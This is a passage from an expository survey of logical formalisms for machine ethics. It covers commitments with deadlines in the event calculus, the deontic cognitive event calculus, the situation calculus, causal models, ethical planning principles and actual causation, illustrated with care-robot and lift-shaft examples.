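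Yolum and Singh wanted trading agents to be able to depart from a fixed sequence of steps. In NetBill, a protocol for selling software online, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and delivery, payment and a receipt follow in that order. If the agents track their commitments instead of their place in the sequence, a merchant can also send the software unasked, as a free trial, and a planner can work out what each side still has to do.

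Some of these operations are too coarse for ethics. The axioms for cancelling and releasing have the same form. Both terminate the commitment, and no fluent records afterwards whether the robot backed out or the patient released it. Yolum and Singh note that a debtor who cancels usually takes on a new commitment as compensation, but the modeller has to add this. Their axiom for delegation commits the new debtor without requiring that debtor's agreement.

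Permissions can be fluents too. Alexander Artikis, Marek Sergot and Jeremy Pitt, who specified societies of agents in the event calculus, distinguish permission from institutional power, which gives an act its official effect. A visitor's signature on a discharge form changes nothing because the visitor lacks this power. A doctor who signs against hospital rules has the power but not the permission, so the discharge is valid even though the doctor has broken a rule.

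### A promise with a deadline

Under Yolum and Singh's definition, the debtor only has to bring about p at some time in the future. Such a promise can never be broken, because the debtor can always keep it later. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, consider the neglect of deadlines one reason commitments had not caught on in practical applications. In their example, a car rental contract, the customer has to return the car by an agreed day. If the car breaks down, the agency normally has to replace it within two days of hearing about the breakdown and owes 20 dollars for each day of delay. The agency also guarantees that the car will work throughout the rental. A duty to achieve something is broken if its deadline passes unmet, whereas a duty to maintain a condition is broken as soon as the condition stops being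 true.

We can give the robot's promise a deadline by adding a fourth argument to C. In the following program, the robot promises at time 0 that the patient will have water by time 3, but is delayed and delivers it at time 4. The program also needs the general rules from the last block of the tablet program.

```
time(0..5).
commitment(c(robot,patient,water,3)).
initiates(promise, c(robot,patient,water,3)).
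initiates(deliver, water).
happens(promise,0).   happens(deliver,4).

terminates(E,c(X,Y,P,D))       :- commitment(c(X,Y,P,D)), initiates(E,P).
happens(breach(c(X,Y,P,D)),D)  :- holds(c(X,Y,P,D),D).
initiates(breach(C),broken(C)) :- commitment(C).
terminates(breach(C),C)        :- commitment(C).
```

Any event that brings about the promised condition ends the commitment. If the commitment still holds at its deadline, a breach occurs, which ends the commitment and makes the fluent "broken" true.

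| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | promise | none | none | breach | deliver | none |
| commitment in force | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| commitment broken | false | false | false | false | true | true |
| patient has water | false | false | false | false | false | true |

The breach occurs at time 3, although nobody acts then, because the program represents the omission as an event with its own effects. If the robot had delivered the water at time 2, the patient would have had it and the commitment would have ended by time 3, so no breach would have occurred. Delivering at time 3 would have been too late, because an effect comes one step after its cause. The delivery at time 4 gives her the water but doesn't undo the breach, since "broken" persists by inertia. A modeller could make the breach initiate a new commitment to apologise, much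 as the rental agency's delay creates a debt.

The program also ends the commitment if a nurse brings the water. This is often right. Under Chesani and colleagues' contract, for example, anyone can pay the rental fee for the customer. But it is wrong for a promise to visit somebody in person, so in that case the modeller has to make the debtor's own action part of the condition.

Duties of this kind fit easily into Berreby and colleagues' framework. A code of conduct could forbid any action that leads to a broken commitment, without changing the rest of the program. Some duties are harder to represent. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn identify shortcomings in how the calculus handles obligations and propose an extension that covers the types they had classified earlier. Another limit is that the condition p in Yolum and Singh's commitments can't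 involve other fluents or commitments. If the robot promises to tell the patient what her doctor believes, the modeller can add a fluent `told_doctors_belief`, but nothing connects it to any particular belief or to whether that belief is true.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute make mental states part of the grammar of their deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). DCEC contains the event calculus and adds operators that apply to whole formulas. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) sets out its syntax and rules.

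Every term in DCEC has a sort, which works like a type in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, fluents, action types and actions. The function *action* combines an agent with an abstract action type, such as giving a tablet. For example, action(robot, give) represents the robot giving a tablet. Actions are a subsort of events, so every axiom about events also applies to actions.

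| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | at time t, agent a knows that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | at t, a believes that φ |
| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | at t, a desires that fluent f hold at t′ |
| I(a, t, φ) | at t, a intends that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, a has a duty that χ under the condition φ, where χ is that an action happens, or doesn't happen, at t′ |

Other operators express perception (P), common knowledge (C) and communication (S). An attitude and its content have separate times, so B(nurse, 5, Holds(in_pain, 2)) means that the nurse believes at time 5 that the patient was in pain at time 2. Operators can also be nested, as in K(robot, 5, B(nurse, 5, φ)), so DCEC can express a promise to report someone's belief.

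The duty operator takes a condition because an "ought" without one leads to contradictions. In the best-known example, adapted here from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, the robot ought to visit a patient, and it ought to be that if it visits, it announces the visit. If it doesn't visit, it ought not to announce one, and in fact it doesn't visit. These four statements seem compatible, but in standard deontic logic they imply both that the robot ought to announce a visit and that it ought not to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their operator blocks the standard list of such contradictions, though they don't show the derivations in that paper.

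Inference rules connect the operators. Whatever an agent knows is true. Perception leads to knowledge, and knowledge to belief. If one agent tells another that φ, the listener comes to believe that the speaker believes φ, which sensibly stops short of believing φ itself. A further rule leads from duty to intention (the formulas above the line justify the one below):

$$\frac{B(a,t,\varphi)\qquad B(a,t,O(a,t,\varphi,\chi))\qquad O(a,t,\varphi,\chi)}{K(a,t,I(a,t,\chi))}$$

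If an agent believes that the condition φ is met, believes that it has a duty χ under that condition, and does have this duty, then it knows that it intends χ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the doctrine of double effect uses this rule to derive the agent's intentions.

### Proof rules instead of possible worlds

Logicians usually explain operators like K and O with possible worlds. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information, and φ is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) follows this tradition and treats the point of view behind a statement as a cognitive world, with axioms that determine how that world relates to reality.

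DCEC defines its operators by inference rules alone, without possible worlds, so understanding K means knowing what justifies a formula with K and what follows from one. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) say in *Learning Ex Nihilo* that they do this because formulas in such logics can be far more expressive than any standard semantics can handle. The choice also makes DCEC easy to extend, because a new operator needs only suitable inference rules.

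Letting the rules define what the operators mean removes an independent check. With a possible-worlds semantics, a logician can prove that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods, or find a world in which a suspicious conclusion fails. Without that semantics, an unwelcome conclusion is part of what the operators mean, and somebody has to notice it. Two such conclusions come up below.

### Contradictions about belief

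Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a further argument for special operators, which they direct at logic programs, including those of Berreby and colleagues and of Pereira and Saptawijaya. These programs are extensional: if two names refer to the same thing, swapping one for the other never changes whether a statement is true. Knowledge and belief don't behave like this. Suppose that an agent a knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer, but not that Moe is the killer. Moe does own the knife. If K is an ordinary predicate, a contradiction follows:

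1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))), given
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)), given
3. Moe = owner(knife), given
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from 1 and 3 by substitution
5. contradiction, from 2 and 4

All three premises can be true together, so the error is in the substitution. A mistake like this would matter in ethics. A robot may know that the patient in bed 4 is allergic to penicillin without knowing that Mr Hill is the patient in bed 4. If it gives Mr Hill penicillin, it harms him by accident, but the substitution would imply that it harmed him knowingly.

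Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids the mistake. Earlier provers reduced modal logic to first-order logic. Some treated the operators as ordinary predicates, which is fast but allows the contradiction above. Others encoded the entire proof system in first-order logic, which is accurate but, in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's words, "excruciatingly slow". ShadowProver alternates between a first-order prover and the rules for the operators.

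Suppose ShadowProver has to prove "the patient needs help" from two premises, K(robot, 1, Holds(in_pain, 1)) and "if the patient is in pain at time 1, she needs help". It first replaces the whole K formula with a single symbol, A, called the formula's shadow. The first-order prover can't derive the goal from A and the conditional, so ShadowProver applies the operator rules to the original formula. One of these rules, that whatever an agent knows is true, yields Holds(in_pain, 1). With this premise, the first-order prover succeeds. In the knife example, the formulas in lines 1 and 4 have different shadows, and since a shadow has no parts, the first-order prover can't substitute "Moe" inside it.

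The finished proof shows every step, which could help a person check the agent's reasoning. A paper by Giancola and Bringsjord, listed among the group's publications (RAIR Lab, 2022), is about turning such proofs into explanations in ordinary language.

Logic programmers have a good reply to the argument. The programs of Berreby and colleagues contain no statements about belief, so they don't contain this contradiction. Adding belief wouldn't have to create it either. In answer set programming, different names stand for different things, so `moe` and `owner_of(knife)` can't be equal, and a programmer would represent ownership as a relation:

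```
owns(moe,knife).
knows(a,killer(owner_of(knife))).
knows(A,killer(P)) :- knows(A,killer(owner_of(K))), knows(A,owns(P,K)).
```

The program doesn't derive `knows(a,killer(moe))`, but it would if we added that `a` knows who owns the knife, which is the right result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume unique names in their definition of a means, although they offer another definition for cases where that assumption fails. They also concede that a full encoding in first-order logic is accurate. Their example therefore refutes the simplest way of representing knowledge. They cite their own earlier work, in which stronger first-order schemes also proved inconsistent, but they say that not every such scheme is inconsistent.

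However, the third rule covers only one pattern of reasoning about killers and knives, and the programmer has to write more rules for other patterns, while DCEC has one general rule for all of them. DCEC can also express that the robot knows some patient on the ward has an allergy without knowing which one, and it doesn't limit how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested. An ASP solver needs a finite set of terms, so the programmer would have to fix a maximum depth in advance. The trolley cases and the medical dilemma don't require any of these features, but they become useful when an agent has to judge lies, secrets or misunderstandings.

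### False belief

In 2008, Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family of logics that includes DCEC, in a formal analysis of the false-belief task. Psychologists use this task to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a hospital version, a nurse puts a tablet in a drawer at time 1 and leaves. At time 2, the robot moves it to a cupboard. The task is to predict where the nurse will look for it.

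The nurse perceived her own action, so she knows that it happened and therefore believes it. If she also believes that putting something in a drawer leaves it there and that nobody has moved the tablet since, DCEC yields B(nurse, 3, Holds(in_drawer, 3)). The tablet isn't in the drawer at time 3, but this is no contradiction, because only knowledge has to be true. A robot that can derive that she is mistaken can also recognise that it ought to tell her. Arkoudas and Bringsjord demonstrated that a computer can carry out this kind of reasoning as a formal proof. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu point out that the logic came with a working implementation.

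The nurse's next step causes trouble. The general rule for belief, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print it, is

$$\frac{B(a,t_1,\Gamma)\qquad \Gamma\vdash\varphi\qquad t_1\le t_2}{B(a,t_2,\varphi)}$$

If an agent believes the statements in Γ at some time, then from that time on it believes everything that follows from them. At time 3 the nurse also believes, by inertia, that the tablet will be in the drawer at time 4. At time 4 she opens the drawer, sees that it is empty and believes that it is empty. But the rule also carries her old belief forward, so her beliefs now contradict each other. Since everything follows from a contradiction, she believes every statement. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the rule describes idealised agents, because people don't believe every consequence of their beliefs. But even an idealised nurse should be able to change her mind. If her belief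 were a fluent, it would end when she opened the drawer.

In later work from the group, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) studies an "adjudicator" agent that has to solve an ethical problem from other agents' inconsistent reports. The operators for mental states are also useful outside ethics. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) uses DCEC, without the operator for duty, to model a room and the agents in it.

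### Weakness of will

An agent shows weakness of will, or akrasia, when it acts against its own judgement of what it ought to do. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, formalised this idea in an earlier version of DCEC. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the informal definition, which has eight conditions:

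1. The agent believes that it ought to perform a certain action.
2. It desires to perform another action, which is forbidden.
3. Performing the forbidden action rules out performing the required one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. At the time of acting, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It performs the forbidden action.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. At some later time, it believes that it should have performed the required action instead.

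Bringsjord and colleagues call the fifth condition "humbling". A person usually feels a surge of emotion when giving in, but the model contains only a mechanical counterpart to this. They demonstrated the definition on two real robots that are tempted to violate the principles of just war. The demonstration shows that a badly designed robot can meet the definition, but not how often robots would. They treat the engineering steps that would prevent it as a separate question.

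The rules of DCEC fit this definition badly. Suppose a robot guard has a duty to spare a prisoner, and believes both that it has this duty and that the condition for it is met. One rule then implies that the guard intends to spare him. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) explains another rule, under which an agent later perceives whatever it intends. Perception leads to knowledge, and whatever an agent knows is true, so the guard spares the prisoner. Under these rules, weakness of will is possible only where the duty isn't real or the agent doesn't think its condition is met. Govindarajulu and colleagues admit that the perception rule ignores agents that fail to carry out their intentions. The 2014 rules include a close variant of the perception rule, but the 2014 paper also divides a robot into modules with separate knowledge bases,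 which might keep a duty in one module from producing an intention in another.

### Virtue learned from exemplars

Virtue ethics starts from character instead of consequences or duties, and defines the right action as the one a virtuous person would perform. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, formalise a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which people identify exemplars through admiration and then study and adopt their traits. Govindarajulu et al. suggest that a robot with stable traits might be easier for people to understand and predict, but they don't claim that virtue ethics is better than its rivals.

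Their definition of admiration is

$$holds(admires(a,b,\alpha),t)\leftrightarrow \Theta(a,t')\wedge B\big(a,t,\;a\neq b\wedge t'<t\wedge happens(action(b,\alpha),t')\wedge \nu(action(b,\alpha),t)>0\big)$$

Agent a admires another agent b's action α if a is pleased (Θ) and believes that b performed α earlier and that α has positive total utility (ν). If a learner admires an agent at least n times, that agent is an exemplar for the learner. A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ of a situation type and an action type, and an agent has the trait if it has performed the action in at least m situations of that type. Once the learner believes that its exemplar has a trait, the learner adopts the trait and performs the action whenever such a situation arises.

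The learner generalizes from particular situations to a type using anti-unification, which replaces the parts where examples differ with a variable. From "hungry(jack)" and "hungry(jill)" it produces "hungry(x)". Two or three examples are enough, whereas statistical methods typically need many.

Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the model in a small simulated market. A seller truthfully describes one new item and one old item while a second agent watches. The second agent forms a general trait from the two cases and, when asked about a third item, answers truthfully after 3.6 seconds of computing. The test shows that the logic can generalise from two examples and act on the result, but not that an agent can discover whom to admire, because the input already stated that the observer considers the seller an exemplar. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still lacks an account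 of uncertainty, a source for the utilities and realistic case studies.

The observer learns a trait under which an agent states x if it believes that x is true and that stating x has positive utility. They call this "a form of honesty", but a seller with this trait has no reason to mention a defect when doing so would do more harm than good. The simpler trait in their earlier paper, to state x whenever x holds, requires too much disclosure. If x can be any fluent, a care robot with this trait would tell every visitor the patient's diagnosis.

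Relying on utility also undermines the claim to have formalised a third kind of ethical theory. Govindarajulu and colleagues object that nobody has shown how a rival account of virtue, by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, differs from consequentialism. But their own agents admire only actions they believe have positive total utility, so the choice of exemplars depends on a judgement about consequences. Separately, they describe a virtue as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, but their printed formula counts all agents, virtuous or not, so a habit of lying would qualify if enough agents shared it.

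## The case for other formalisms

Moral questions about an action are usually comparative. Whether a robot was right to grab someone depends on whether a shout would have been enough, and whether the grab harmed her depends on what would have happened otherwise. The event calculus derives what follows from a single record of events, so to compare options, Berreby and colleagues had to number their simulations and add the number to every predicate. This is a reason to build an ethical agent on a formalism that already has alternatives in its language, such as the situation calculus, structural causal models or planning languages.

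One case will serve to compare them. A visitor is walking towards an open lift shaft and will fall in at time 2 unless she has stopped by then. A robot can warn her, which makes her stop, or restrain her, which also makes her stop but leaves her in its grip until it lets go. In the event calculus, the following lines are enough, together with the general rules from the tablet program:

```
time(0..4).
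initiates(warn, stopped).      initiates(restrain, stopped).
initiates(restrain, held).     terminates(release, held).
initiates(fall, hurt).
happens(fall,2) :- not holds(stopped,2).
```

If the robot does nothing, she is hurt from time 3 onwards. Either action prevents this if taken at time 0 or 1, but is too late at time 2.

### The situation calculus

The basic situation calculus has no timeline. In Raymond Reiter's version, which machine ethicists use, a situation is a history: the sequence of actions performed since the start. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. The possible histories form a tree that branches wherever more than one action is possible. For each fluent, a successor state axiom covers everything that can change it:

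$$Held(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a=restrain \,\vee\, (Held(s) \wedge a \neq release)$$

The visitor is in the robot's grip after an action if the action was restraining her, or if she was already in its grip and the action wasn't letting go. Because the axiom is an equivalence, it implies that no other action changes whether she is in the robot's grip, which solves the frame problem for this fluent. Another axiom, Poss(fall, s) ↔ ¬Stopped(s), defines when a fall is possible.

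Every branch of the tree is an object in the logic, so one formula can cover all of them. Many people think that restraint is acceptable only as a last resort. The robot has another way to stop the visitor if

$$\exists s\,[executable(s) \wedge Stopped(s) \wedge \neg\exists s'\,(do(restrain,s') \sqsubseteq s)]$$

that is, if some possible history stops her without containing an act of restraint (⊑ means that one history is the beginning or the whole of another). The history do(warn, S₀) meets this condition, so restraint isn't a last resort. The formula covers histories of any length, whereas Berreby and colleagues can compare only the simulations they have set up, each with a last time point.

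The situation calculus also has a programming language, Golog, in which a modeller can write "warn her, and if she keeps walking, restrain her" as a single complex action. Hofmann, Schupp and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories*, say they prefer the situation calculus because the event calculus lacks such a language. Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, extend the situation calculus to obligations about complex actions.

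The situation calculus is weak at representing events that the robot doesn't cause. In S₀ a fall is possible, but the axioms don't make it occur. If the robot waits twice, the result is a valid history in which the visitor is still unhurt, so the axioms don't imply the harm that follows from the robot's omission. The modeller has to add a rule that she falls when she reaches the shaft, and this requires some representation of time. Simultaneous events cause a related problem. Since do takes one action at a time, a shout and a fall at the same moment must be put in order, and the order determines whether she is saved. In the event calculus both can happen at time 2, and the rules imply that she falls.

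Researchers have extended the situation calculus with time stamps, overlapping actions and processes that have a start and an end. However, Hofmann and colleagues prove that once actions carry real-valued times, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a situation of a given kind is reachable, even with finitely many objects. The cause is arithmetic on time values. In one of their proofs, real-valued fluents act as the counters of a simple abstract computer, so deciding reachability would mean deciding whether any such computer eventually halts. They avoid this by using clocks that all advance together and that a modeller can only reset to zero or compare with whole numbers. Event calculus programs in ASP avoid the problem by using a finite set of integer time points, which is an even stricter limit.

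### Ethical agents in the situation calculus

*Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2020) encodes a consequentialist and a deontological approach in answer set programming within a situation calculus framework. The two approaches gave different results when applied to scenarios with autonomous cars and social robots.

In 2021 the group added knowledge, using a relation K(s′, s) which means that an agent in situation s considers it possible that it is in s′. Some actions change only this relation. In the group's running example, a car can't stop in time for a pedestrian and can either drive straight on, which kills one person, or swerve into a side road where, unknown to the car, two people are crossing. The car can also perform an action called sense-left. Before sensing, it considers both an empty and an occupied side road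 possible, and afterwards only an occupied one. Comparing branches of the tree in the usual way can therefore show whether the car should look before acting. The robot at the lift shaft could likewise check whether the visitor is wearing headphones before it relies on a shout.

A later paper from the group concerns the ethical principles themselves. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, treat a principle as a function that takes a set Π of admissible plans, all of which reach the goal, and selects the permissible ones. For utilitarianism the function is

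$$EP_{util}(\Pi,s_0)=\{\pi\in\Pi \mid goodness(\pi)\ge goodness(\pi')\text{ for all }\pi'\in\Pi\}$$

Another principle, No New Harm, forbids plans that bring about a new harm, unless that harm results from every admissible plan. Harm Avoidance extends this to harms that existed at the start.

Their example is a robot in an office building when a fire breaks out on the top floor. It can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order. The employees are injured unless the robot evacuates them first, and the building suffers more damage the longer it burns. When both injuries and damage count as harms, Harm Avoidance permits no plan, because evacuating first leads to avoidable damage and extinguishing first leads to avoidable injuries.

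Limarga and colleagues then check five principles against fifteen general properties, eight from ethics and seven from social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of choosing among options. Only utilitarianism always permits at least one plan. Results like this hold for every possible case, so they reveal more about a principle than a table of verdicts on one medical dilemma. But the definitions refer only to sets of plans and what is true at the end of each, so a modeller could apply them unchanged to event calculus simulations.

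### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea, consists of variables and equations that determine the value of some variables from the values of others. For the visitor at the lift shaft, three equations are enough:

$$\begin{aligned} Stopped &= (Warn \wedge Hears) \vee Restrain\\ Held &= Restrain\\ Hurt &= \neg Stopped \end{aligned}$$

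To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we set it to that value, ignore its own equation and recalculate the other variables. Suppose the robot warned the visitor and she fell anyway. The first equation implies that she didn't hear. If we keep that fact and set Restrain to true, Stopped becomes true and Hurt becomes false, so restraining her would have prevented the injury. If we set Warn to false instead, Hurt stays true, so the warning made no difference.

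Abduction in the event calculus can establish that she didn't hear, and a second simulation with a different action then leads to the same conclusions. But the calculus has no formula for "would have", so the modeller has to organise these steps separately. Equations also allow interventions on conditions, such as setting Stopped to true without specifying what stopped her, whereas a fluent in the event calculus changes only through an event. This makes causal models a natural choice for questions of responsibility, and most current definitions of actual causation use them. HERA, a system for ethical reasoning in robots that Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in 2017, also represents dilemmas as causal models.

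What the three equations lack is time. They don't distinguish a warning at time 0 from one at time 2, which comes too late. The usual solution is a separate copy of each variable for each time point, with equations such as

$$Stopped_{t+1} = (Warn_t \wedge Hears_t) \vee Restrain_t \vee Stopped_t$$

This equation amounts to a successor state axiom. A model with one for every fluent contains much the same information as an event calculus program, but the modeller has to write inertia into each equation by hand.

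The simple model also doesn't distinguish a condition from a change. Held = true can mean that the robot has just seized the visitor or that it has had hold of her all morning. The difference often matters in ethics, for example between declining to start a treatment and stopping one that is under way. The event calculus makes this distinction by representing seizing as an event and being in the robot's grip as a fluent. Pearl himself, with Mark Hopkins, proposed a combination in 2007 that puts structural counterfactuals inside the situation calculus.

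### Planning languages

Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, argue that ethical principles should judge the whole sequence. A utilitarian who judged each step separately would have to reject any plan that begins with a sacrifice, however large the eventual benefit. They extend a planning language called SAS+ with outside events that occur at fixed times and with a utility for each action and each fact. The visitor's case looks like this:

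| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Variables | moving, held, hurt (each yes or no) |
| Robot's actions | warn: moving becomes no; restrain: moving becomes no and held becomes yes; release: held becomes no |
| Outside event at time 2 | fall: if moving is yes, hurt becomes yes |
| Initial state | moving yes, held no, hurt no |
| Goal | hurt no |
| Utilities | hurt no: 5; hurt yes: −5; held yes: −1; everything else: 0 |

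The table below shows the verdicts on three plans under Lindner and colleagues' definitions. The last column shows what they proved about how hard it is to check a plan in general.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Warn | Restrain | Do nothing | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state is better than its final state | yes | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
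| Do no harm | leaving out actions never removes a harm from the final state | yes | no | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan avoids any of its final harms | yes | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | no final harm is a means to the goal | yes | yes | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the first and fifth tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has positive utility | yes | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

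Polynomial checks stay manageable as plans grow. For the other two classes, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and PSPACE-complete problems are probably the harder ones. Harm and means are hard to check because the test has to consider every subset of effects. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing either effect alone leaves the room lit, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing all effects of a kind at once doesn't work either, because pressing a toggle switch twice has the same result as never pressing it. Lindner and colleagues point out that earlier work, including that of Berreby and colleagues and of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, overlooks the need to check every subset.

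A planning language states the agent's goal explicitly, so the program can treat that goal as the agent's intention. The trace of the care robot's tablet included no such goal. Planners can search for good plans as well as judge given ones, and Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tested several ways of generating plans that do no harm. Their verdicts are also fairly easy to explain. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a method that extracts a minimal reason for a verdict, such as one bad action in the plan, and can compare the plan with an alternative.

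On the other hand, the robot performs only one action at a time, and simultaneous outside events must not interfere with each other. The modeller also has to list the possible times of each outside event in advance, whereas an automatic event in the event calculus can occur whenever its preconditions hold. Lindner and colleagues also still rely on moral labels. Their deontological principle forbids the push in the trolley problem only because they have labelled it as bad, with a utility of −1.

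### Whether the choice changes the verdict

Researchers on both sides say that the choice of formalism matters little. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their approach is compatible with the situation calculus, and they sketch how to apply their double-effect test to planners and to models of decisions under uncertainty. Limarga and colleagues think their work would be easy to recast in another formalism. Lee and Palla translated both the event calculus and the situation calculus into answer set programming, so the same solvers can run either. Two of Berreby's co-authors, Bourgne and Ganascia, later used another formalism in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022).

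For small, finite cases they are right. But replacing the event calculus inside DCEC would take some work. DCEC's formulas about belief and intention refer to time points, and in a branching tree "the visitor is unhurt at time 3" can be true on one branch and false on another. Each such formula would have to specify which branches it is about.

The published systems give different verdicts on the visitor's case, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the logic. Suppose the robot seizes her and lets go once she is safe. Lindner and colleagues and Limarga and colleagues evaluate only the final state, in which nobody is holding her, so they rate this plan as highly as a warning. Berreby and colleagues evaluate events, so they could count the seizure as a harm even though its effect has ended. Lindner and colleagues suggest handling such cases by adding a fact that becomes true when harm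 occurs and stays true.

With that fact in the model, suppose the visitor is deaf, so that only restraint can save her. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle forbids restraint, because without it she would not suffer the harm of being seized, and permits the robot to stand by. No New Harm permits restraint because every plan that reaches the goal includes it. The principles disagree because do-no-harm compares restraint with doing nothing, while No New Harm compares it only with plans that reach the goal.

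The baseline also matters in the fire example. Limarga and colleagues include a principle they call hedonism, which requires a plan to leave things better than they were at the start. If goodness is measured by the number of uninjured employees, no plan passes, not even immediate evacuation, because nobody is injured yet when the fire breaks out. A warning at the lift shaft would fail for the same reason. They trace the principle to Berreby and colleagues, whose test of benefits versus costs instead adds up the events an action causes, and an evacuation could count as a helpful event. Comparing each plan with what would happen if the robot did nothing would also solve the problem, and a modeller can do that in any of these formalisms.

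Adding up conditions instead of changes can also distort the test of proportionality. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills two as a side effect, with each survivor worth 1 and each death −1. Its final state has a utility of −1, so it fails Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect. If the modeller adds three unaffected people who are alive before and after the plan, the total rises to +2 and the plan passes the proportionality test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this by counting only the fluents that an action initiates or terminates. But using the event calculus does not guarantee that the problem is avoided, since Berreby and colleagues' model raised a treatment's score in the same way for patients it did not affect.

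Questions about last resorts and deadlines do depend on the formalism, at least in its basic form. If the only gentle way to stop someone takes six steps, an event calculus program that ends at time 4 won't find it and will classify restraint as a last resort. The situation calculus formula has no such limit. If the robot has promised to close the lift doors by time 3 and nobody does anything, the basic situation calculus stays in the initial situation, S₀, so the deadline never passes and the robot never counts as breaking its promise.

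## What an agent caused, prevented or allowed

A trace lists what happens but not what causes what. In the trace of the care robot's tablet, the dispenser beeps at time 2 and the patient is free of pain from time 3, but the beep doesn't contribute to her relief. Comparing the first state with the last doesn't establish responsibility either. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Camilo Sarmiento, Gauvain Bourgne and three colleagues imagine a hitman who shoots one of the people on the tracks before anyone diverts the trolley. The victim is alive at the start and dead at the end, so anyone relying on that comparison would wrongly blame the death on whoever throws the switch.

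To judge responsibility, we need to know whether a particular event caused a particular outcome. This relation is called actual causation, and it differs from a general law such as "speeding causes accidents".

### The but-for test

The best-known test for actual causation is whether the outcome would have occurred without the act. Lawyers call it the but-for test, and the idea goes back to David Hume. It fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it with another rock if she hadn't thrown hers. Because the bottle would have shattered anyway, by this test Suzy's throw didn't cause the shattering. Berreby and colleagues reject the test for this reason, since Suzy is surely responsible whatever Billy was going to do.

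This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. In over-determination, more causes are present than are needed to produce the outcome. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, gives the example of three factories that each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. Any two would have been enough, so the test counts none of the three as a cause.

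Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test within structural causal models. Suppose both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first:

$$\begin{aligned} SuzyHits &= SuzyThrows\\ BillyHits &= BillyThrows \wedge \neg SuzyHits\\ Shatters &= SuzyHits \vee BillyHits \end{aligned}$$

If we set SuzyThrows to false, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Halpern and Pearl also let us hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold BillyHits at false, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. This compares what happened with a world in which Billy's well-aimed rock somehow doesn't hit an intact bottle. Halpern has admitted, in a remark that Sarmiento and colleagues quote, that this is "sort of violating the way the world works".

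The event calculus allows a different approach, which is to follow the chain of events that did occur.

### Chains of effects and preconditions

The 2015 rules of Berreby and colleagues build this chain from information that the program already contains. An event leads to a fluent by making it true, and a fluent leads to an event by being one of its preconditions. In the notation of the tablet program, the main rules are:

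```
consequence(E,F) :- happens(E,T), initiates(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
consequence(F,E) :- happens(E,T), needs(E,F), holds(F,T).
consequence(X,Z) :- consequence(X,Y), consequence(Y,Z).
```

When the robot gives the patient the tablet, the tablet enters her stomach. This is a precondition of absorption, which makes her drowsy, so her drowsiness is a consequence of the robot's action. The beep is also a consequence of that action, but it has no further consequences because it is not a precondition of any event. Suzy's throw likewise leads to the shattering, while Billy's has no consequences because it never happens.

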